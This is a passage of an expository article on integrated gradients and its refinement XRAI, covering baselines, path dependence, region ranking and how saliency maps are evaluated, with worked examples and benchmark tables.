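# Blur Integrated Gradients, Guided Integrated Gradients and XRAI: Three Refinements of Integrated Gradients for Images

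## Integrated gradients on images, 2017 to 2019

XRAI, Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG) and Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG) are methods for explaining the predictions of image classifiers. Each method takes a photograph and the label a neural network gave it, and maps the parts of the photograph that contributed to that label. Researchers at Google published them in 2019, 2020 and 2021 respectively. All three build on integrated gradients (IG), a general method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied to photographs, retinal scans, text and molecules in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The later methods are attempts to fix problems IG had with photographs. Its maps were grainy, and they changed depending on a starting image that the user had to choose.

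### Adding up gradients along a line

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs that this field usually uses for testing, has 1,000 classes, such as "goldfinch" and "fireboat". The network's last step typically exponentiates and rescales its raw scores so that they are positive and add up to one. People read the resulting softmax scores as probabilities. To explain a prediction, one picks a class, usually the class with the highest score, and asks how its score $F(x)$ depends on the pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the image $x$.

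An attribution is a number that a method gives to each input feature (here usually a pixel) for its share in the prediction. A saliency map shows each attribution at its place in the image. The simplest saliency map displays the size of the gradient of the score $F$ at each pixel. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$, each of which is the rate at which the score changes when only that pixel value changes slightly.

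The raw gradient can be zero even for an input that determines the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although the output depends on nothing else. Real classifiers flatten out too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the online journal Distill, plots the output of the Inception V4 network as a photograph gradually brightens from black. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes.

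IG gets round this by looking at the whole climb. It needs a second input $x'$, the baseline, which is meant to carry no information; for photographs the usual choice is a black image. It then averages the gradient over all the images on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, and multiplies by the distance the pixel has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

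In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The attribution is the average gradient, 1/2, times the distance, 2. This equals 1, the full rise in the output.

No one can do the integral exactly for a deep network, so in practice a program takes $m$ evenly spaced images along the line and averages their gradients:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

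Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral. They advised choosing a baseline that scores close to zero for the class and shows a complete absence of signal. The second condition is needed because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can also score zero for "elephant", and attributions measured from it would partly describe the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions, though the researchers thought black might give cleaner pictures of edges.

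### Axioms, and other paths

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks," the paper that introduced IG, justifies the formula by properties that any attribution method ought to have. It relies on these properties because, it reports, every experimental test considered mixed up the effects of a bad attribution method, a badly behaved model, and oddities of the altered images used in the test. The later sections use five of the properties.

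- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.
- Linearity: the attributions of a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that one could swap without changing the function, and that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal attributions.
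- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their designers built them.

Completeness also provides a practical check. If the attributions do not roughly add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline, the sum has too few steps.

The straight line is only one way to get from baseline to input. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be any smooth path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. A path method gives pixel $i$ the attribution

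$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

and each path makes a different method. Adding the integrands of all the pixels gives the rate at which $F$ itself changes along the path, so the grand total is $F(x) - F(x')$ whatever the route. Completeness therefore comes free with every path, and cannot help anyone choose between them.

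A product of two inputs shows how much the attributions can depend on the choice of path. Let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$. On the straight line both inputs equal $\alpha$, so each integral is $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha$ and the attributions are $(1/2, 1/2)$. Suppose instead that $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 before $x_2$ changes. While $x_1$ changes, $x_2$ is 0, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0 and $x_1$ gets no attribution. Then $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1 while $x_1$ stays at 1, which gives attributions of $(0, 1)$. The attributions sum to 1 on both paths.

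Sundararajan and colleagues gave two arguments for the straight line. First, they cited a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing the costs of a joint project, and wrote that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance together. Second, they gave a proof that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Theorists later disputed the uniqueness proofs. Sundararajan and colleagues also conceded that other methods preserve symmetry if averaging over several paths is allowed. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, IG gives the whole value to $x_1$, the smaller input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching features on one at a time, gives each input 1/2. They called a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective, which seems right.

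### Two faults on photographs

The formula multiplies by the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, so a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline gets zero attribution, however heavily the network's output depends on it. With a black baseline, this applies to every black pixel. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, showed an image of a black beetle on a light background where IG attributed nothing to the centre of the beetle and highlighted the bright background instead. In the Distill article's example of a killer whale, the whale's black parts stay dark on the attribution map. The consequence could be worse in medicine. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for a set of skin-cancer images because dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma and the lesion itself would get almost zero importance.

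Changing the baseline to another colour means that pixels of that colour get no credit instead. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that any constant baseline has this problem, and proposes drawing baselines from a whole dataset and averaging the results. A random noise baseline has a milder version of the problem, since some of its pixels will happen to match the image. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that black images and noise images are both outliers, unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A blurred copy of the photograph looks more natural as a baseline, but pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit.

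Multiplying by the difference from the baseline can be defended. In a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, most people would call $w_i x_i$ the contribution of feature $i$, and IG with a zero baseline gives exactly that. And if the baseline stands for "nothing here", a feature at its baseline value should get no attribution. But in a photograph, no pixel value is reserved for absence. As *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, the baseline has to be a legitimate input, so a black pixel may be a missing pixel or part of a beetle. The question remains open. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) still separates the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients, and notes that the distance gives more weight to features farther from the baseline.

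The other fault is that IG maps of photographs tend to be grainy, with attribution dense on the object if all goes well but plenty of bright specks elsewhere. In the Distill article's example, the attribution for "goldfinch" highlights the green background. Some background attribution may be correct. The 2017 IG paper includes a picture of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where the leaf also gets attribution, and points out that context may really contribute to a prediction. Nobody has a ground truth for what a network relies on, so calling attribution "noise" is partly a judgement by eye.

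Still, there are reasons to think that much of it is noise. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see. The classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated by a large fraction of the largest entry in the gradient. Ordinary training doesn't force derivatives to vary smoothly. IG averages gradients over many images, which should reduce the noise, but the Distill plots show large gradients concentrated at small $\alpha$, so a good part of the map comes from nearly black images that no one would want explained. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) later traced part of the grain to large, correlated gradients on irrelevant pixels along the straight-line path.

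### Two neighbours: SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, SmoothGrad, adds different random noise to each of many copies of the photograph, computes a saliency map for each copy and averages the maps. Noise of about 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and they saw little further change beyond 50 copies. One can apply SmoothGrad to IG as easily as to the plain gradient. Their evidence was a visual inspection of a random sample of 200 images, in which they judged the SmoothGrad maps more coherent than those of IG.

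*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method that later ones usually had to outperform. It works with the last convolutional layer of a network instead of the pixels. A convolutional layer slides small learned filters over its input, and each filter produces a map of where it responded. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each map in the last such layer, and averages that gradient over all positions to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. For VGG, a standard classifier of the time, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the photograph. The map is smooth and specific to the class, so in a picture of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat. However, it lacks fine detail and does not satisfy completeness.

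### The randomisation tests of 2018

A tidy saliency map may have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) checked whether each method's maps changed when they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. They also checked whether the maps changed when they trained the network on shuffled labels, so that it memorised its training set (to above 95% accuracy) but did no better than chance on new images. If the map stays the same, it cannot help anyone debug the model, however convincing it looks. An edge detector, which involves no model, produced pictures much like some of the saliency maps.

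Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and IG's result was in between. When the weights of an Inception v3 network were randomised block by block from the output downwards, the bird in a photograph of a junco was still visible in the IG map after several blocks. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when computed on absolute values, but when signs were included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

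Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, a reply to an earlier workshop version of this work, attributed the high rank correlation to how it was measured. In MNIST, the set of handwritten digits they tested, nearly 80% of a typical image is black. With a black baseline, any network, trained or random, gives those pixels zero attribution, and so many shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1. The correlation dropped to about 0.4 when they counted only the non-black pixels. It remained at that level because both maps are multiplied by the same image, and two random vectors each multiplied by the image correlate at 0.424 on average. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation went to zero.

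The two sides largely agree on the numbers. IG's signed values depend on the learned weights, but many saliency maps show absolute values. In those maps, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ adds a faint copy of the photograph to whatever the gradients contain, and a viewer can easily mistake that copy for an explanation. Sundararajan and Taly stated explicitly that they were not showing such methods to be trustworthy, and they agreed that the visualizations needed more careful work.

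### Where a remedy can act

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the reference point and the path as separate choices that each help determine what an attribution means. Both can be changed in IG. One can keep the straight path and replace the black baseline image, or integrate from more than one baseline and combine the results, as XRAI does with black and white. One can also change the path. Blur IG, introduced by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, does this partly to remove the baseline as a separate choice, while Guided IG uses the model's gradients to choose the path. The remaining option is to group pixels after the integration. Because attributions are additive, they can be summed over a patch of the image, where stray positive and negative values partly cancel. XRAI, the earliest of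 the three methods, relies mainly on this grouping.

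## XRAI (2019), which scores regions instead of pixels

XRAI keeps IG's straight-line path. It computes IG attributions for every pixel, divides the image into regions, and ranks the regions by how much attribution they contain for their size. Google Cloud, which offers the method commercially, says in *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* that the name stands for "eXplanation with Ranked Area Integrals". Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) called the method SIG in *Segment Integrated Gradients*, an earlier version of the XRAI paper. They moved from pixels to regions partly because IG failed a test on images of only two pixels.

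### A test with two pixels

The test uses an invented classifier whose behaviour is known everywhere. Its input has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which each take values from 0 to 255. The score is 1 at the point (127, 127) and a random number between 0 and 0.5 at every other point of a 20 by 20 grid. Smooth interpolation gives the scores between grid points. Moving either pixel from the peak to a neighbouring grid value brings the score below 0.5 and flips the prediction, so a good attribution method should give both pixels some credit at the peak.

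The plain gradient attributes nothing to either pixel, because the gradient at a peak is zero. IG does better in total, since completeness makes the two attributions sum to $f(127,127) - f(0,0)$. But Kapishnikov and colleagues generated many of these random surfaces and found some on which IG gave one of the two pixels an attribution of zero.

For example, suppose the baseline (0, 0) scores 0, and the straight line from there crosses random terrain to a point that scores 0.3, then climbs the peak to a score of 1. The two pixels matter equally on the peak, so each gets half of the remaining 0.7, or 0.35. Before the peak, the score may fall as $x_1$ rises and increase as $x_2$ rises. On that stretch, $x_1$ could get −0.35 and $x_2$ could get 0.65, which add up to the required 0.3. Over the whole line, $x_1$ then gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1.

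Kapishnikov and colleagues turned the requirement into an axiom, Perturbation-ε. Hold every feature fixed except $x_i$, and suppose that setting $x_i$ to zero lowers the score by $\Delta y$. The axiom then demands

$$\mathrm{attr}(x_i) \ge \epsilon\,\Delta y$$

for some chosen $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. It relaxes an older property, Sensitivity-1, which demands that the attribution equal $\Delta y$ exactly. In the two-pixel test, setting either pixel to zero costs at least 0.5, so an attribution of zero breaks the axiom for any positive $\epsilon$.

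Whether this is a fault in IG depends on what one wants from an attribution. Kapishnikov and colleagues wanted some locality: the network's behaviour far from the photograph should not affect how much credit a pixel gets. They pointed out that a different random initialisation or learning rate could change that distant behaviour without changing anything near the peak. But IG was built to divide up the whole change in score between the baseline and the input, and on these surfaces much of that change really does happen on the terrain. Nor is the problem peculiar to the straight line. The Shapley–Shubik method, which here has only two orders to average, gives $x_1$

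$$\tfrac12\big[f(127,0) - f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(127,127) - f(0,127)\big]$$

The right-hand bracket is at least 0.5, but the left-hand one can be as low as −0.5, so this attribution can also be close to zero.

So the test mainly shows that IG depends on the whole path, which is already clear from the formula. This dependence is still a drawback for somebody debugging a classifier, who usually wants to know what matters in a particular photograph. The test doesn't measure how often trained networks behave this way, since it uses random surfaces. The axiom also gets weaker as images get larger. If all $n$ pixels of an image are decisive and the attributions add up to 1, no method can satisfy the axiom for an $\epsilon$ above $1/n$.

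Based on the test, Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed adding the attributions of pixels together. The separate attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ may be unreliable, but their sum is always right. (They put the sum at 1.0, which holds exactly when the baseline scores zero.) This argument for regions is weaker than it looks, because the two pixels make up the entire image, and completeness guarantees the sum only for an entire image. The same failure can occur with regions. If the score depends on the average brightness of each half of a photograph, through the same random surface, the IG attributions in one half can add up to zero even though that half is decisive.

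Kapishnikov and colleagues observed that, in real photographs, IG's attributions were more reliable when summed over areas large enough to cover an object. Summing cancels errors that differ from pixel to pixel, but not errors shared by the whole region.

### From pixels to a ranking of regions

XRAI divides the image into segments using a graph-based method that Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher published in 2004. Each pixel starts as its own segment. Two neighbouring segments merge if the colour difference across their shared border is no larger than the differences inside them, plus an allowance that shrinks as the segments grow. A larger scale parameter increases this allowance and so generally produces larger segments.

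To keep the result from depending on one setting of the scale parameter, Kapishnikov and colleagues ran the segmentation six times, at scales of 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1200, and ignored segments smaller than 20 pixels. Each run covers the photograph, so segments from different runs overlap. On average, there are about 1,000 segments per image. A dog's eye might be one segment at a fine scale and part of the head at a coarser one.

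XRAI then widens every segment by 5 pixels. Segment borders tend to follow the edges in an image, and the attributions on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together. Without the widening, a border lying exactly on the edge would separate them.

Before XRAI, *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) described a way to score regions at several scales. The method replaces one region at a time with random values, measures how the prediction changes, and combines the maps from the different scales. The paper's maps for pictures of a violin and a Samoyed dog depend heavily on the scale. Such methods have to run the network again for each region they test, while XRAI needs only the gradients for IG, however many segments there are.

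With pixel attributions and segments in hand, the algorithm builds up a mask one segment at a time. Let $A_i$ be the attribution of pixel $i$, $s$ a segment, and $M$ the set of pixels already in the mask, which starts empty. The published pseudocode scores each segment by the average attribution of the pixels it would add:

$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i}{|s \setminus M|}$$

XRAI adds the highest-scoring segment to the mask, rescores the remaining segments, and repeats until the mask reaches a chosen area or fills the photograph. The explanation is the order in which XRAI adds the segments. A user can stop at any area and look at the mask so far. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the mask covers one bird at 3% of the area and both at 10%.

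Averaging over the union of the segment and the existing mask, instead of over only the new pixels, can change the ranking. For example, suppose segment A has 100 pixels whose attributions sum to 30. Segment B lies elsewhere and has 400 pixels whose attributions sum to 60. Segment C contains all of A plus 50 more pixels whose attributions sum to 5.

| Segment | Pixels | Sum | Score at the start | Score after A, new pixels only | Score after A, union with the mask |
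|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | in the mask | in the mask |
| B | 400 | 60 | 0.15 | 60/400 = 0.15 | 90/500 = 0.18 |
| C | 150 | 35 | 0.233 | 5/50 = 0.10 | 35/150 = 0.233 |

Both rules pick A first. The new-pixels rule then picks B and the union rule picks C, although the pixels C adds are less important on average than those B adds.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose the mask has area $m$ and average attribution $D$, and a segment would add $a$ new pixels with average attribution $d$. The union score is

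$$\frac{mD + ad}{m + a} = D - (D - d)\,\frac{a}{m + a}$$

Once the mask holds the densest part of the picture, $d$ is below $D$ and every addition lowers the average. The union rule picks the segment that lowers it least, which favors small segments as well as important ones. So it tends to add small pieces around the edges of the mask before it moves to a second large object. This may look tidier in a picture with one main object. With several objects, the new-pixels rule seems better, because the goal is usually to find the next most important region.

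XRAI's ranking step does not depend on which method produced the attributions. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) describes replacing IG in XRAI with other attribution methods and comparing the top-ranked 1% to 5% of a scan with regions marked in advance. Google researchers later used Guided IG in XRAI. The public *Saliency Library* from PAIR, a research group at Google, can run XRAI on a model in any software framework if the user writes a function that returns the model's gradients.

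### The cat and the dog

XRAI keeps the signs of attributions when it adds them up. Kapishnikov and colleagues supported this choice with a photograph of a cat and a dog, in which the gradient of the "cat" score outlined both animals. The dog's pixels affect the "cat" score because softmax scores must add up to one, so if the dog disappears, the "dog" score falls and the "cat" score rises. A map of the gradient's size without its sign therefore looks much like the output of an edge detector for any class.

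IG gave both positive and negative attributions for the "cat" score, but their total was positive inside a box around the cat and negative inside a box around the dog. A method that sums signed attributions by region will rank the cat first and the dog last.

Kapishnikov and colleagues explained this result by completeness. Adding the cat to an empty image raises the "cat" score from about 0 to 1.0, and then adding the dog lowers it to 0.6. If the background doesn't affect the score, the cat should get an attribution of 1.0, the dog −0.4, and the background about 0.

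That reasoning is only approximate, because IG brightens both animals together rather than adding one after the other. Completeness only requires the attributions to sum to 0.6. If the dog were added first, the "cat" score would stay near 0 and the cat would then raise it to 0.6, leaving the dog with almost no attribution. The size of the dog's share therefore depends on the order, just as the attributions for a product of two inputs depend on the path. The sign is more certain, since the dog gets no positive credit in either order. The negative share also depends on the softmax. For the network's raw "cat" score, the dog would get a negative share only if the network had learned to treat dogs as evidence against cats.

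Summing signed attributions also lets XRAI remove grain. In a photograph of a balloon, some background areas contain pixels with large attributions, but these sum to nearly zero over each segment, so the segments drop out of the top 5% of the area. However, XRAI cannot distinguish a segment where nothing matters from one where strong evidence for the class is canceled by equally strong evidence against it, because both score about zero. The difference is visible only in the pixel map.

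### Do two baselines treat every pixel equally?

XRAI averages IG attributions over two baselines, one black and one white, so that dark objects such as the black beetle can receive attribution. If black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel of value $x$ lies at distance $x$ from black and $1 - x$ from white. These distances add up to 1 whatever the colour, so Kapishnikov and colleagues concluded that all pixels get an equal chance of contributing.

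The conclusion does not quite follow, because the two distances multiply different gradients. Write $\bar g_b$ for the pixel's average gradient on the line from the black image, and $\bar g_w$ for its average gradient on the line from the white one. The averaged attribution is

$$\tfrac12\big[x\,\bar g_b - (1 - x)\,\bar g_w\big]$$

The minus sign is there because the pixel gets darker along the line from white. A black pixel now gets $-\bar g_w/2$, so the beetle is visible again. But if both averages equal the same value $g$, as they would for a linear model, the attribution becomes $g(x - \tfrac12)$, which is zero for a mid-grey pixel instead of a black one. For a linear model, averaging over black and white baselines gives exactly the same result as using one mid-grey baseline.

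Deep networks are not linear, so the two average gradients can differ, and a grey pixel can then get credit. Suppose a pixel on an elephant's flank has $x = 0.5$, and the "elephant" score rises both as the pixel brightens from black ($\bar g_b = 0.6$) and as it darkens from white ($\bar g_w = -0.4$). The attribution is then $\tfrac12(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.25$. Two baselines therefore work well for a grey object if moving towards grey from either side raises the score, but badly if the score rises with brightness everywhere.

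The scheme does have practical advantages over random baselines. A random baseline gives a different map on every run, and Kapishnikov and colleagues worried that its noise could form adversarial patterns that cause spuriously high attributions. Two fixed baselines also take half the computing time of four random ones. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* still suggests using a black and a white baseline to improve results. Google Cloud's version of XRAI also offers a blurred copy of the photograph as a baseline, an option borrowed from Blur IG, but the path from that baseline to the photograph is still a straight line.

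### The randomised-label check

Kapishnikov and colleagues repeated one of the 2018 sanity checks on handwritten digits. They computed IG maps with black and white baselines for a network trained on random labels and another trained on the correct labels. The attributions were scattered for the first network but lay on the strokes of the digit for the second. From this visual comparison, they judged that IG with two baselines passes the check.

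They did not show the corresponding XRAI maps. They argued that XRAI operates on IG's output, so if IG depends on the model, XRAI must too. This is true of the ranking, but the segments come from the photograph alone. A random-label network and a trained one get the same 1,000 segments, with borders that follow the outlines of real objects. Even a meaningless ranking would start with some neat shape, such as a wing or a wheel. A viewer could easily take this as evidence that the network relies on wings or wheels, the kind of mistake the 2018 checks were supposed to expose. IG's maps at least look random when the network is random. A side-by-side comparison of XRAI maps would have been a better test of XRAI.

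### Borders drawn without the model

Using segments that don't depend on the model has other drawbacks, most obviously a loss of detail. XRAI ignores segments under 20 pixels and widens the rest, so it can't single out a thin line or a small mark. Still, on a photograph of a Sussex spaniel, it picked out both eyes and the snout separately, whereas Grad-CAM started from one eye and spread outwards. Despite the loss of detail, XRAI scored well above IG in the 2019 tests and mostly matched or beat Grad-CAM.

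Google Cloud warns that XRAI does not work well on low-contrast images that are all one shade, such as X-rays, or on very tall or very wide images, and that very large images may slow it down. It recommends plain IG for X-rays. Low contrast is probably a problem because neighbouring patches merge easily during segmentation when colour differences are small throughout the image, and the borders that remain may have little to do with anatomy.

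Even in an ordinary photograph with clear edges, the segments may not match anything the network uses. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) makes this objection to XRAI and to SWAG, a rival method by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues that uses gradients to weight superpixels, which are small patches of similar pixels. The paper's example is a photograph of a person and a car, from a dataset with ten classes, none of which is "human". Felzenszwalb's method gives separate segments to parts of the person, and even to details like the door handle, because edges surround them. An explanation built from these segments draws the viewer's attention to the person, who may matter little to the classifier.

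Boubekki and colleagues proposed taking the segments from the classifier itself. Their method records the network's activations at several depths and enlarges each layer's activations to the size of the image, so every pixel gets a long list of numbers. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then groups pixels with similar lists. In the car photograph, with five clusters from the three deepest of five recorded layers, the person shared a segment with the wheels. She got her own segment only when they raised the number of clusters to ten. The clustering starts randomly, so the segments can differ from run to run. But these segments should at least change when someone randomises the network's weights, which would remove the problem of segments looking like objects whatever the weights are.

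Boubekki and colleagues' own measurements support XRAI more than the objection suggests. In photographs of birds, they found a cluster of activations that covered heads, tails, eyes and long feathers, and in one picture a watermark. They compared the average saliency that each method gave to this cluster and to all the others. On correctly classified birds, XRAI gave the cluster 0.544 and the others 0.358, while IG gave 0.446 and 0.441. This is one class in one set of small images, but it suggests that summing over edge-based segments highlighted parts of the bird that IG's pixel maps had not separated from the rest.

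Studies disagree about how much the choice of segmenter matters. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) reports that changing the superpixel algorithm had minimal effect on gradient maps averaged over superpixels. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) claims in its full title that segmentation and smoothing matter more than the choice among methods that hide parts of the image. Segment size may explain some of the disagreement. The gradient study recommends 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels, or about 25 to 50 pixels each on a standard 224-by-224 image. Superpixels that small fit inside most objects, so their exact borders matter less. XRAI's segments are much larger, and a misplaced border can join an object to its background.

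### Learned segmenters

Felzenszwalb's method compares colours and does not recognise objects. Newer segmenters learn from data. The best known, the Segment Anything Model (SAM) of 2023, can outline most things in a photograph. Researchers have tried SAM mainly with LIME, an older method that hides random sets of segments, records the score each time, and fits a linear model to estimate how much each segment contributes. In a synthetic task, *AttributionLab* (2023) found LIME substantially more faithful with SAM's segments than with Felzenszwalb's. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) arranges SAM's segments in a hierarchy, so a user can choose between a whole airliner and its parts. Researchers are still studying how best to segment images unlike photographs, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares segmentation strategies for LIME on pictures of documents.

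These results apply only partly to XRAI. LIME hides segments, so a bad border changes the altered images it feeds to the network, whereas in XRAI it changes only which attributions are summed for each segment.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use a method closer to XRAI. They average a saliency map over each segment, as XRAI does in its first step, but their segments come from a learned model that finds regions by name. The names let them combine results from many photographs, which XRAI's unnamed segments do not allow. They also widen their segments, by two pixels, because saliency maps tend to be strongest at the edges. For 100 photographs of chihuahuas, they asked the model for twelve regions, and the eyes had the highest average rank. In a test with watermarks added to pictures of zebras, the watermark had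 an average attribution of 0.0135, against 0.0051 for the mane. Hinns and Martens note that their overall rankings depend heavily on the segmentation, since a region the model misses goes to the bottom of the list for that image.

*Less is More* (2025) describes an experiment on bird photographs that kept the attribution method fixed and switched between SAM's regions and simple superpixels. Even a well-outlined region can contain pixels that push the prediction in opposite directions, and a method that treats the region as a single unit cannot rank them separately. For example, if SAM outlines a bird perfectly, but the bill counts for the predicted species and the wing counts against it, a single mask gives both the same score. XRAI's six overlapping scales partly address this problem, because a small segment around the bill can enter the ranking before the larger one that contains the whole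 bird.

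## How XRAI was measured in 2019, and what those measures assume

It is hard to test whether XRAI ranks the right segments first, because nobody knows which parts of a photograph the network relied on. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a set of X-rays in which every image of a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A classifier trained on these images will learn to use the cross. An accurate map will then highlight the cross, and a person who expects to see the tumour will call it a bad map. Outlining the object by hand doesn't help, because the classifier may also use the background, for example if a bird species appears in ImageNet only against trees.

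Artificial pictures avoid the difficulty. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted circles, squares and triangles onto crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They took the backgrounds for every class from the same pool, so only the shape could indicate the class. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy, so it is reasonable to treat the shape as the correct explanation. But a method that does well on these pictures may not do well on photographs.

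No one knows the correct attribution map for a photograph, so Kapishnikov and colleagues scored maps indirectly. They blurred a photograph, restored only the parts that a map ranked highest, and measured how much they had to restore before the network's prediction returned. They also compared maps with outlines that people had drawn around the objects.

### The softmax and accuracy information curves

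The softmax information curve (SIC) and the accuracy information curve (AIC) come from the same procedure:

1. Blur the whole photograph heavily.
2. Restore the original values of the top-ranked pixels, say the top 10%. The result looks like a photograph with a shallow depth of field, so Kapishnikov and colleagues named it a bokeh image, after the photographers' word for that effect.
3. Compress the bokeh image in the WebP format, and divide its file size by that of the compressed original. This ratio is the information level.
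4. Run the network on the bokeh image. For SIC, divide the softmax score of the original label by its value on the full photograph. For AIC, record whether the network's answer is correct.
5. Repeat with more pixels restored and with many photographs, group the bokeh images by information level, and plot the median softmax ratio (SIC) or the accuracy (AIC) of each group. The score is the area under the curve.

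Suppose a bokeh image with only a goldfinch's head in focus compresses to 30% of the original's size. If the network gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.72 on that image and 0.90 on the full photograph, the image contributes a softmax ratio of 0.8 at an information level of 0.3. A map scores high when the network's confidence recovers while the file is still small. In the later Guided IG paper, Kapishnikov and colleagues defended SIC because it evaluates a map by the model's output, without human labels.

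Kapishnikov and colleagues rejected the share of pixels restored as the horizontal axis because it heavily penalises methods that produce connected regions. With the same number of pixels, a grainy map can spread sharp points over much of the photograph, while a region map covers one patch. Pixels also differ in how much they convey. A cat is easy to recognise from a sketch, but not from a patch of fur with the same number of pixels.

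File size biases the comparison in the opposite direction, against scattered pixels. An isolated sharp pixel in a blurred surround is hard for a compressor to predict, so scattered pixels take up more bytes than the same number in one patch. The file size therefore grows faster as a grainy map's pixels are revealed, which leaves its curve less room to rise. Penalising grain is defensible because people find cluttered maps harder to read, which was one of the reasons given in 2019. But readability is separate from faithfulness to the model, and SIC mixes the two. The paper that introduced SIC also introduced XRAI, which outputs compact regions, so the choice of axis needs more scrutiny than it would in an independent test.

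### XRAI and Grad-CAM nearly tie

Kapishnikov and colleagues computed both scores on ImageNet validation images for two classifiers that were standard at the time, ResNet50 and Inception.

| Method | ResNet50 SIC | ResNet50 AIC | Inception SIC | Inception AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
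| IG, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Plain gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |

"XRAI: Better Attributions Through Regions" states in a plot caption that XRAI "outperforms all other methods while GradCam follows closely". This is correct for the two curves the caption covers, where XRAI leads Grad-CAM by 0.017 on SIC for Inception and by 0.001 on AIC for ResNet50. The full table includes an exception, SIC for ResNet50, where Grad-CAM leads by 0.011. Because the gaps are this small and the paper gives no error bars, it is fair to treat XRAI and Grad-CAM as tied.

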